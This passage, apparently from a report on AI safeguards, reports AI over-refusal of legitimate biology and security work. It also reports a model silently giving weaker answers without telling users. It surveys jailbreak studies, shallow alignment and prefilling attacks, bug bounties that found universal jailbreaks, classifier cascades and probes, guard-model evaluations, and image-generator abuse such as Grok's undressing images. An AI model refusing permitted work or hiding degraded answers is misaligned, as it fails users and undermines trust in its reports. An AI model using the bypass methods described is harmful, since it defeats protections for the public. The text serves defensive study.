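Wei and colleagues tested these explanations by building attacks based on each one. For some attacks, they also tried close variants without the feature thought to make them work, and these mostly failed. The results support the explanations, but the team had no access to the developers' training data and describes its evidence as indirect.

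The main targets were GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two of the leading models of early 2023. The team started with 32 harmful requests based on the developers' own safety testing. When the requests were made plainly, GPT-4 gave one harmful answer and Claude gave none. But for every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked against each model. On 317 further requests, at least one of the three strongest attacks worked for 96% of the requests against GPT-4 and 99% against Claude.

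Claude's results also show why patching known attacks is not enough. Claude resisted every role-play attack, and there is evidence that Anthropic had trained it to do so, but it remained vulnerable to other kinds of attack. As a side effect of this training, Claude also refused a harmless control question in the role-play format.

A larger model is not necessarily safer. Certain encoded requests failed against GPT-3.5 Turbo because it could not read them, but GPT-4 understood them and answered some. Wei and colleagues conclude that each new ability can create a vulnerability unless safety training expands to cover it, and that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect.

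The success rates are a poor guide to models released three years later, since the random search by Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for two of the four models it targeted. The underlying causes look more durable. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new evidence for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually.

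### The first few tokens

Qi and colleagues found another weakness in refusal by comparing the next-token probabilities of a safety-trained model and its base version throughout harmful answers. The two models differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. The team calls this shallow safety alignment.

Most of the safety effect came from the opening words of a response. The chat version of Llama began 96.1% of its responses to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Making the base version, which had no safety training, begin with a refusal phrase cut its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%. The same change cut the rate for Google's Gemma-7B from 85.4% to 1.0%. When an answer began with five tokens of harmful content, the safety-trained Llama continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and after forty tokens in 57.0%. This reliance on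 the opening words also helps explain why six small retraining updates on harmful examples raised that model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Ordinary training does little to extend safety behaviour beyond the opening of a response. People who write example refusals do not write ones that start by helping and then stop. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so the reward model rarely has one to penalise.

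Lyu and colleagues add a mathematical explanation. Once a refusal is under way, even a base model can predict how it will continue, so the later tokens have little to teach it. Suppose the base model already gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε. Then the gradient of its next-token probabilities, which measures how strongly a small change in the weights would alter them, is smaller than

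C · √(2ε)

where C is a constant that limits how sensitive the network's raw scores are to its weights. As ε approaches zero, so does the learning signal. The data only partly fit this assumption. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but the team defends values of around 0.5 as already high for open-ended text. With ε at 0.5, the bound is simply C, which does not force the signal to shrink at all. The theorem describes a plausible mechanism, and it does not establish how much of the shallowness in real models comes from it.

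Safety training can affect more than the first few tokens of an answer if developers design it to. Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama further on 256 harmful requests, paired with answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. They mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. When an answer already opened with five harmful tokens, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with forty it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model's win rate on a general helpfulness test dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. An automated attack that optimises the wording of the prompt still succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%.

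Those experiments used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and 2024. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still calls the alignment of current models shallow, but it relies on Qi and colleagues for that claim. Its remedy also intervenes at the start of the answer, but replaces the stock refusal phrase with an explicit assessment and decision that govern the rest.

Other fixes try to keep the model safe throughout its response. Lyu and colleagues found that an answer can turn harmful even after a long refusal, so extending the refusal by a fixed number of tokens is not enough. They train the model to recover from the worst of a random sample of these failures, which made it more resistant to them and kept its defense against several common jailbreaks competitive. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* finds that DPO's loss is poorly suited to learning refusal. The paper's method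 combines recovery training with targeted unlearning, which tries to remove harmful knowledge as well as suppress it, and the paper reports much greater robustness to a wide range of jailbreaks.

*SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and compares their probabilities with the base model's at every token. On safety prompts, the difference stays large through the reasoning and the final answer, while on general prompts it stays small. This is good evidence that the training changes more than the opening of a response, but weaker evidence of safety, because the comparison measures how far the probabilities moved, not whether an attacker can move them back.

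### Signals inside the network

The opening words of a response seem to largely determine the outcome, so *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) examined what determines those words. It studied two older models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. Probes could tell harmful prompts from safe ones in very early layers, but on reasoning problems they stayed near chance for the first 11 layers. The paper then tested the models with the components in those layers that mattered most for reasoning switched off, and concluded that safety alignment does not depend on deep reasoning. This conclusion goes slightly further than the test supports, because a network can represent a prompt as harmful and still answer it.

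*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested this more directly in four newer open-weight reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. A probe read the model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning and predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal. Given one case that ended in refusal and one that did not, the probe gave the refusal the higher score 84 to 95% of the time. The first token's text was almost useless as a predictor, so the information lay in the internal activity. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end.

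The reasoning that followed rarely changed the outcome. Ri and colleagues cut it off after its first fifth and generated eight final responses from each fragment. They measured how divided the responses were with 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that refuse. This equals 1 for an even split and 0 when all eight agree. The average was below 0.2, roughly the value when 95% of responses agree. Turning reasoning off left the majority outcome unchanged for 70 to 97% of prompts. Where reasoning did make a difference, it moved each model along a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and avoiding over-refusal, and no model improved at both.

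These findings weaken the case for deliberative alignment without refuting it. The study did not include o1 or o3, and an early signal is not a defect when a prompt is clearly harmful or harmless. A probe shows only that information is present in the model's activity, so it cannot prove that refusal depends on that signal alone. Still, a model's written reasoning about a policy is poor evidence that the reasoning determined its answer. Ri and colleagues also tested training methods meant to encourage deliberation and found that they mainly made models more prone to over-refusal.

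*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses the internal signal to restore refusal partway through a harmful answer. The method inserts the markers that normally open the assistant's turn well into the answer and reads the model's internal activity there. This activity separates harmful answers from harmless ones, and the separation improves as the answer gets longer. A model that continues a harmful answer may therefore still carry the information that the answer is harmful, even though this information no longer affects what it writes.

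### Training against rare outputs

RLHF is also less effective against failures that are already rare, because it directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the model produces that answer during training. An answer with a probability of one in a million appears about once in a million samples, so progress against it almost stops. Penalising one bad answer may generalise to similar ones, but this is not guaranteed.

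In October 2025, Zhao and colleagues proposed a method called RePULSe that goes looking for these answers. A second model learns to generate outputs that score badly but that the main model could plausibly produce. Its target is to draw each answer x in proportion to

p(x | c) · exp(−β · r(x; c))

where a larger β puts more emphasis on the worst scores. The training software then lowers the main model's probability of giving those answers, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. Because p changes during training, the second model keeps adapting to whatever failures remain.

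The first test of RePULSe was a toy problem in which a small model completed one phrase with at most two tokens. The answers were short enough to calculate the total probability of bad words (mostly swear words) without sampling. Standard methods reduced this probability quickly and then made little further progress. RePULSe reduced it much further while keeping nearly the same average reward.

The larger experiments used models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters and 20,000 prompts, some adversarial. RePULSe needs about twice the computation per step, so the team gave it half as many updates as the other methods. It still achieved a better trade-off between average performance and the share of very low-scoring answers, although for the smaller model this held only where such answers were rarest. It also appeared to make an automated attack less successful, but that test covered only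 ten prompts.

The same reward model guided the training and defined a bad output, so neither the training nor the evaluation would catch a harm that it failed to detect. The models were also tiny by commercial standards, and their answers were at most 100 tokens long. Zhao and colleagues warn that the second model may have too little to learn from if the first starts out with few bad outputs, as a leading commercial model probably does. A second model at commercial scale would itself be dangerous if someone stole or released it.

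### What ordinary users gain

Ordinary users do not search for prompts on which safety training fails, so a model's average behaviour matters more to them than its worst case. Safety training greatly improved average behaviour on plain requests, even in older models. In tests by Qi and colleagues, it cut Gemma-7B's rate of harmful answers from 85.4% to 2.1%. The tests used direct instructions of the kind a careless or impulsive user might type.

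OpenAI asked outside reviewers to rate answers to 2,000 benign and malicious ChatGPT prompts related to illicit behaviour. The reviewers used their own judgement instead of the company's policy. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe or borderline safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and gave the lowest rating to half as many of GPT-5's answers as o3's. Because the prompts came from a risky subject area, a typical user would see unsafe answers far less often than 10% of the time.

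The same reviewers compared the two experimental models that differed only in safety training. The models' safety ratings were close, at 90% for safe-completion and 87% for refusal training. The difference in helpfulness was much larger, with reviewers preferring the safe-completion answer in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-training answer in 30%. For people with a legitimate question on a sensitive subject, the main gain from the newer method was a more useful answer.

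## Classifiers that check prompts and outputs

Safety training makes harmful answers less likely but doesn't eliminate them, so developers add guardrails to catch the rest. The usual guardrail is a classifier that scores how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. Developers can retrain a classifier without touching the main model, and they can make it stricter or more lenient by changing a single number.

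### From a written policy to a blocked answer

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic wrote the policy for their classifiers as a "constitution", a set of plain-English rules describing both permitted and forbidden content. The rules covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A version for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and household chemicals, but forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted substances. The team found the rules on permitted content essential for limiting over-refusal.

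The team then uses the rules to generate training data. A language model without safety training writes prompts for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model filters out accidental refusals. The team translates and paraphrases these examples, rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, and adds model-generated attacks. Contractors supply a large pool of ordinary harmless requests.

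The classifier is a language model fine-tuned on all this material. It produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which the system acts. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for their prompt and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. One such limit was at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. Customers of commercial moderation services cannot always choose a threshold. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) points out that some services return a verdict without the underlying probability, so outsiders cannot measure how the services would perform at different thresholds.

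When a score crosses the threshold, the system can block the request, stop the answer partway, warn the user or reroute the request to a weaker model. Mistakes at this stage can make a correct classification useless. In one test of Anthropic's system, an apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software fault that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

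### Prompts, answers and whole exchanges

A classifier that checks the prompt can stop a request before the main model writes anything, but it has to predict from the prompt alone what the answer will contain. A classifier that checks the output examines the answer itself. But users expect to read the answer as the model writes it, so the classifier has to run before the answer is complete.

Sharma and colleagues trained their output classifier to estimate, after each token, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system cannot take back text that the user has already read, and it does not restart an answer once it has stopped. The score that matters after t tokens is therefore the highest one so far:

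s(t) = max σ(z(k)) over all k ≤ t

Here z(k) is the classifier's raw score at token k, and σ converts it to a probability. The system stops the answer as soon as s(t) exceeds the threshold. Training on this maximum from the start can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token provides a learning signal, so the team began by training on every token's score and gradually shifted to the maximum.

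Checking prompts and outputs separately misses some attacks. An attacker can scatter a harmful request through a long, innocent-looking prompt, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looks harmless without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange classifier that catches many of these attacks. It scores the prompt first, then keeps scoring the answer together with the prompt.

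These classifiers are all external: they run a separate model over the text. *PGuard* (2026) contrasts them with native guardrails, which use signals from inside the model they protect. The simplest native guardrail is a linear probe. If a(t) is the list of the model's internal activations at token t, the probe estimates

P(harmful) = σ(w · a(t) + b)

where training sets the weights w and the constant b. The main model computes the activations anyway, so the probe is almost free. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues put the cost at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

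Training a probe for streaming is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange, and many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly. Ordinary training would push the probe to treat those openings as suspicious. To address this, the team averages the raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token cannot trigger a block. They also weight each position in training in proportion to exp(z̄(t)), where z̄(t) is the averaged score, so positions that look harmless count for little. The resulting probe held the attack success rate to about 1.4% on roughly 7,000 recorded attempts to extract weapons information, almost as good as an external classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

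A cascade checks all traffic with a classifier that needs little compute, then passes suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive one, which decides whether to block them. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra compute but does not bother the user, so developers can make that stage very sensitive. However, an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second.

In Anthropic's final design, a probe monitors every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier. The system then blocks or allows each escalated exchange based on a weighted sum of the two raw scores, 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. To check whether the two make different mistakes, Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on recorded attacks. The probe's scores agreed less with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. This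 is better evidence of independence than a stated design goal, but the team chose the best weighting for each pair of classifiers on the same attacks it used to compare the pairs, which may overstate how well the combination performs.

### How Constitutional Classifiers held up

Anthropic first tested a prototype with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about weapons. From usage logs, Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. But the prototype also refused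 about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much for a commercial product.

The team then trained smaller classifiers with a longer list of permitted content, this time against chemical weapons. With safety training alone, 86% of synthetic jailbreak attempts succeeded, and adding the classifiers cut this to 4.4%. The classifiers required 23.7% more computation. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Refusals rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry.

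Another comparison added the safeguards one at a time. On a random sample of prompts from the bug bounty, attacks succeeded 16% of the time against a model without safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the prompt classifier cut the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The initial 16% is low because many attackers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers and no longer asked for anything very harmful.

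In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public demonstration in which people tried to break a system that blocked questions about chemical weapons. According to the accompanying announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. This shows that the classifiers could be broken, though breaking a live service would probably take more effort. In the demonstration, an automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would struggle to judge, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

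The successor went through several versions, and Cunningham and colleagues had people attack each one. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The table gives computing overhead as a percentage of that of the team's version of the older design.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Relative overhead | Share of live traffic refused |
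|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe with external classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The cost fell sharply, and Anthropic estimates the final system's overhead at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The gain in robustness is less certain because very few attacks succeeded. With one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the oldest system's rate. The classifiers also protected different Claude models in different tests, and the team changed the questions and payments partway through.

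Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the original paper to 0.05%. The drop is about a third when measured against the team's rebuilt version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of traffic.

No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. No one found one for the two-stage cascade during its bounty either, but experts outside the programme later did, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty with no winner shows that a jailbreak was hard for the participants to find, given the rewards offered.

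A jailbreak that gets past the classifiers may also make the model less capable, and so less useful to the attacker. Two of the disguises that defeated the older classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The loss differed between the two disguises, so a better one might preserve more of the model's ability.

### Guard models that anyone can download

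Developers who cannot train their own classifiers can use open guard models, which vary considerably in coverage. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard 3 sorts text into 14 hazard categories in eight languages, while Google's ShieldGemma covers only sexual content, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment. *Opir* (2026) notes that PolyGuard's training data span 17 languages, and that IBM's Granite Guardian also checks whether an answer is grounded in the documents it draws on.

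*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) independently tested ten such models on 1,445 prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy at 85.3%, followed by the Allen Institute's WildGuard at 82.8% and Granite Guardian 3.3 at 81.0%. The Llama Guard models allowed 97 to 99% of the harmless prompts but caught only 4.5 to 21.8% of the harmful ones. Part of this failure may come from a difference in what counts as harmful. Many of the test prompts were jailbreaks copied from the internet, and a jailbreak template without a dangerous question may not fit any of Llama Guard's hazard categories.

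Young also wrote 145 new prompts, many of which presented harmful requests as research or business tasks. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on these. Young suspects that some guard models were trained on the public prompts. That is plausible, but the comparison may exaggerate the effect. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones were, so a guard model that tends to allow requests would do worse on the new set even if it had never been trained on the public one. The new prompts may also be harder.

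Granite Guardian 3.2's accuracy differed by only 6.5 points between the two sets, the smallest gap among the ten models. But it was also one of two guard models that sometimes wrote harmful content instead of returning a verdict. Developers who install a guard model should therefore keep its raw output from reaching users.

Comparisons also depend on how testers treat borderline verdicts. Qwen3Guard can label text "Controversial", and *PGuard* counts that label as unsafe in its tests. A tester who counted it as safe would find fewer false alarms and more misses from the same model.

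Most of these models learn a fixed list of hazards in training, but a shop, a school and a games forum need different rules. Some newer guard models accept a written policy at run time, so an operator can change the rules by editing a document. *TRACE* (2026) lists three families that support user-defined categories: NVIDIA's NemotronGuard, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and YuFeng-XGuard. The last two also explain their verdicts. This flexibility complicates testing because a score depends on the wording of the policy as well as on the model. OpenAI's model, for example, has no default policy, so *AprielGuard* (2025) had to write one before running a comparison.

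*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models follow such policies. Ten general-purpose models and five guard models were given 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty, and had to identify which rules each conversation broke. In the easiest policies, each rule could be applied on its own. The next level added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest restated everything using invented concepts. GPT-5.5 did best, but it identified the exact set of broken rules in only 54.0% of cases at the easiest level, 35.3% at the next and 12.9% at the hardest.

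Those figures overstate the problem for a guardrail that only needs to block. The policies average about 21 rules, and a model that judged each rule correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole set right only about 53% of the time. A system can block a conversation after detecting any one violation, so it doesn't need to judge every rule correctly. But an operator who has to explain a decision to a user or a regulator does need the system to identify the correct rule. The drop at the second level is also a concern because exceptions and conditions are common in real policies.

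### Why most flags are false alarms

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier flags 99% of harmful requests and 0.5% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it flags 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its flags are correct.

In general, if π is the share of requests that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

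share of flags that are correct = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Raising d from 99% to 100% barely changes the result, but cutting f to 0.05% reduces the false alarms to about 500 and raises the share of correct flags to about 17%. For most flags to be correct, f has to fall below about one in 10,000, roughly the rate of harmful requests. This is why developers work hard to cut f by fractions of a percent. Anthropic's final system refused 0.05% of traffic, or 500 requests in a million. If one request in 10,000 were harmful and the system caught them all, 400 of those 500 refusals would be mistakes.

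A single flag is therefore weak evidence against a user, but several flags on one account could be much stronger. If one account in 10,000 sends only harmful requests and the rest send only harmless ones, then with the same error rates, a second flag in a row would raise the probability that an account is malicious from 2% to about 80%, provided the errors were independent. Errors on the same account are seldom independent. A toxicologist or a penetration tester, who breaks into systems with the owner's permission, may trigger the same false alarm every day, so a rule that bans accounts after a few flags would affect legitimate specialists most.

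A low share of correct flags does not mean that the threshold is wrong. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful given its score, L the expected harm from answering a harmful request and c the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile when p · L is greater than (1 − p) · c, which means when

p > c / (c + L)

If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the system should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. The harm from a miss, L, depends on uplift and severity, so developers should base the threshold on the risk assessment. They can justify far more false alarms for biological weapons than for rude jokes. The harm from a false alarm, c, depends on what happens after a flag. Rerouting a harmless request to a weaker model usually inconveniences the user less than refusing it, which makes a stricter threshold easier to defend.

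### The safety margin in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic applied this reasoning openly when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which the company offers with fewer safeguards to selected partners. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign. The company calls this range of requests the "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

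The margin also protects against small jailbreaks. If an attacker's wording gets slightly past the classifier's boundary, the attacker gains answers to requests that are probably harmless, but still has to get through the rest of the margin to reach seriously harmful answers.

Anthropic later published the four categories of request that its cyber classifiers are meant to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
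|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
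| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, except for false alarms within the safety margin |

Anthropic prohibits activities that are far more useful to attackers than to defenders. High-risk dual-use work is harder to classify, because the same penetration test can be a crime or a paid service depending on whether the system's owner has agreed to it. A classifier cannot determine consent from the text alone, so Anthropic blocks the whole category for now.

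Anthropic uses marginal risk to decide which software flaws Fable 5 should be allowed to find. It wants to block the model from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss and to let it find the rest, since defenders need to know what to fix. The boundary between blocked and allowed flaws will therefore move as competing models improve, even if Fable 5 stays the same. Someone has to keep testing those models, and the classifier has to estimate how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it.

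### What over-refusal costs users

According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Fable 5 at launch automatically passed flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. The same rule applied to distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's answers. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic had said fewer than 5% of sessions would trigger a switch. That average doesn't show how often the switch affects people whose whole job falls within a restricted subject. Immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that standard cancer terminology set off the safeguards. Bai (2026), in *I guardrails di Claude Fable 5 fanno scattare falsi positivi*, quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, who said that the model refused even to read a blog post connected to cybersecurity.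 Anthropic replied that the filters were deliberately conservative and stricter than ideal.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% with the classifiers active. Rerouting alone can hardly explain the drop, since the much older Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on the same benchmark in tests by Cunningham and colleagues. The evaluation probably counted many blocked questions as wrong. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of tasks for AI agents, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 completed itself and 17.6% for those rerouted to Opus 4.8. The rerouted tasks may have differed in difficulty, but the figures suggest that switching models lowers quality somewhat without making the service useless.

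Rerouting is a fair substitute for refusal only if users know about it. Otherwise, false alarms go unreported, because only users could report them. Fable 5 at first gave weaker answers to requests about developing advanced AI models without notifying users. Bai cites Anthropic's estimate that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust the model's answers or measure its ability. The company quickly switched to visible rerouting, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

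Later changes to Fable 5 both raised and lowered its false-alarm rate. While the model was suspended in June after a reported bypass, Anthropic trained a new cyber classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost every biology question blocked, so that people in other fields could use the model while work on the classifier continued. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then spent several weeks rewriting the constitution with outside experts, setting out harmless uses in detail, before producing new training data and retraining the classifier. In August, the new classifier cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly on everyday questions about health and education. Anthropic says it still generally catches harmful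 and dual-use research requests, but gives no detection rates for the old and new versions, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection the company gave up for the improvement. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that professional biologists cannot yet use Fable 5 for research.

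## Image and video generators

Sexual images of real people made without their consent, and sexual material depicting children, are harmful as soon as they are generated. By contrast, a user who gets prohibited biological information from a chatbot must still succeed in a laboratory before anyone is harmed. Deleting an image later limits how many people see it but does not undo the harm.

In the expected-harm formula, this means that p₁, the chance of causing the harm with the model's help, is close to 1 once a request gets past the safeguards. For this kind of harm the formula becomes roughly

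H ≈ N · b · (1 − p₀) · v

Here N is the number of attempts, b is the chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards, v is the severity of one image, and p₀ is the chance that the same person would have made the image with another tool. The value of b is now the failure rate for a single request rather than for a project that needs dozens of correct answers. A safeguard that stopped 99.9% of three million such requests would still let through 3,000 images, each of which would harm someone by itself. p₀ may be high for a determined abuser, because undressing apps already exist, but it is close to zero for someone who would never have looked for one.

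The output is also harder to judge, because the harm can depend on facts the image does not show. The same picture of a woman in underwear may be an advertisement or an act of abuse, depending on whether she consented.

### Training images, prompts and erased concepts

Developers can start by removing sexual and abusive images from the training data, so that the model has fewer examples to learn from. Software compares each image with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and classifiers look for new ones. Both miss some. *Hundreds of images of child sexual abuse found in dataset* reports that researchers found more than a thousand such images in a training set of billions, despite efforts at safety filtering. Stricter filtering can discard many harmless images, since a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% removes a million of them out of every billion. A generator trained on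 perfectly clean data could still produce harmful images, because it can combine things it learned separately into an image unlike any in its training set.

A prompt filter stops a request before the generator runs. It takes little compute and can catch blunt requests, but the wording of an image request often doesn't show whether it is harmful. "Put her in a swimsuit" is routine in a clothing shop but abusive under a stranger's selfie. Blocking particular words also lets through similar requests that use different ones. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that after a ban on bikini pictures, xAI's chatbot Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

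Concept erasure changes the model's weights so that a prompt for an unwanted concept no longer produces it. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from noise and remove a little of it at each step. Let ε(x, t) be the noise that the model predicts in a noisy image x at step t without a prompt, and ε(x, c, t) its prediction with the prompt c. The prompt's influence on the image is the difference

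d = ε(x, c, t) − ε(x, t)

One form of erasure keeps a frozen copy of the original model and retrains the working model so that, for the unwanted concept c, its prediction matches

ε(x, t) − η · d

where η sets the strength. A prompt that used to steer the image towards the concept now steers it away. But the target still contains ε(x, t), the original model's unprompted prediction, so the method does not try to remove everything the model knows about the concept. It retrains the response to particular prompts, and other inputs may still lead to the same image. This is the mismatched generalisation that weakens refusal training in language models. A large η can also spoil related images, such as medical drawings, and anyone who holds the weights can train the concept back in.

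### Finished images, uploaded photographs and provenance

A classifier can inspect the finished image before the user sees it, whereas chatbots show an answer while they write it. The check also catches harmful images that came from innocent-looking prompts. It cannot determine whether the person shown consented, and it can only estimate age from appearance. Because missing a harmful image does so much damage, the developer should set a low threshold for blocking, even though this will also block some lawful pictures of young-looking adults.

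A classifier that checks every frame of a video has many chances to make a mistake. A ten-second clip at 24 frames per second has 240 frames. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless frames, and the system blocks any clip with a flagged frame. If the errors are independent, the system would block about 21% of harmless clips (1 − 0.999²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.21). The real share should be lower, because neighbouring frames look alike and errors tend to fall in the same clips. Checking only a few frames reduces false alarms and takes less computation, but it can miss a brief harmful moment.

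Most people are not famous enough for a generator to reproduce their faces from a name alone, so an abuser usually has to supply a photograph. A service can refuse uploads that show real people, or allow edits to the background but not to the body or clothes. These restrictions protect private individuals more directly than the other safeguards, but they also block legitimate uses, such as trying on clothes virtually, and they work only in the parts of the service where the company has turned them on.

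Provenance marks record that a machine made or altered an image. Some are signed data attached to the file, which a screenshot does not preserve. Others are watermarks, faint patterns in the pixels that survive more handling but can be damaged by heavy editing. According to *EU adopts the AI Omnibus*, a statement by the European consumer organisation BEUC, EU law requires labels on AI-generated content from 2 August 2026, with a delay until 2 December for systems already on the market. Labels help against deception, and they could help police work out which abuse images show a real child in danger. They do much less to protect an adult shown in a sexual image. Women shown in Grok's pictures objected to them even though the pictures appeared under the chatbot's own account, which made their origin clear.

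### What Grok allowed and what xAI changed

xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content in Grok in August 2025 (TechSpot, *Grok generating thousands AI undressing deepfakes every hour*, 2026). On 29 December, according to The Independent, the social network X, which xAI owns, added a feature for altering real photographs. People could ask Grok's public account to remove the clothes from a picture of a woman or child, or to put them in a bikini or a sexual pose, and the account would generate the image and post it publicly in a single step.

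Elon Musk, who runs both companies, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Conger and colleagues report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days starting then, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. Undressing tools already existed, but this one was free, public and built into a large platform. The fourteenfold rise is a good reason not to treat N as fixed when assessing such a product.

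Grok's account soon posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards" (quoted in Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*), but a chatbot's post is poor evidence of what its developer is doing. An X spokesperson told TechSpot that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, but those consequences would come only after the harm was done.

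The first real restriction came on 8 January, when X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images but did not make the safeguards any harder to get past. On 14 January, X also banned prompting the account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". Conger and colleagues found that the ban did not extend to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, found that people had used the app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

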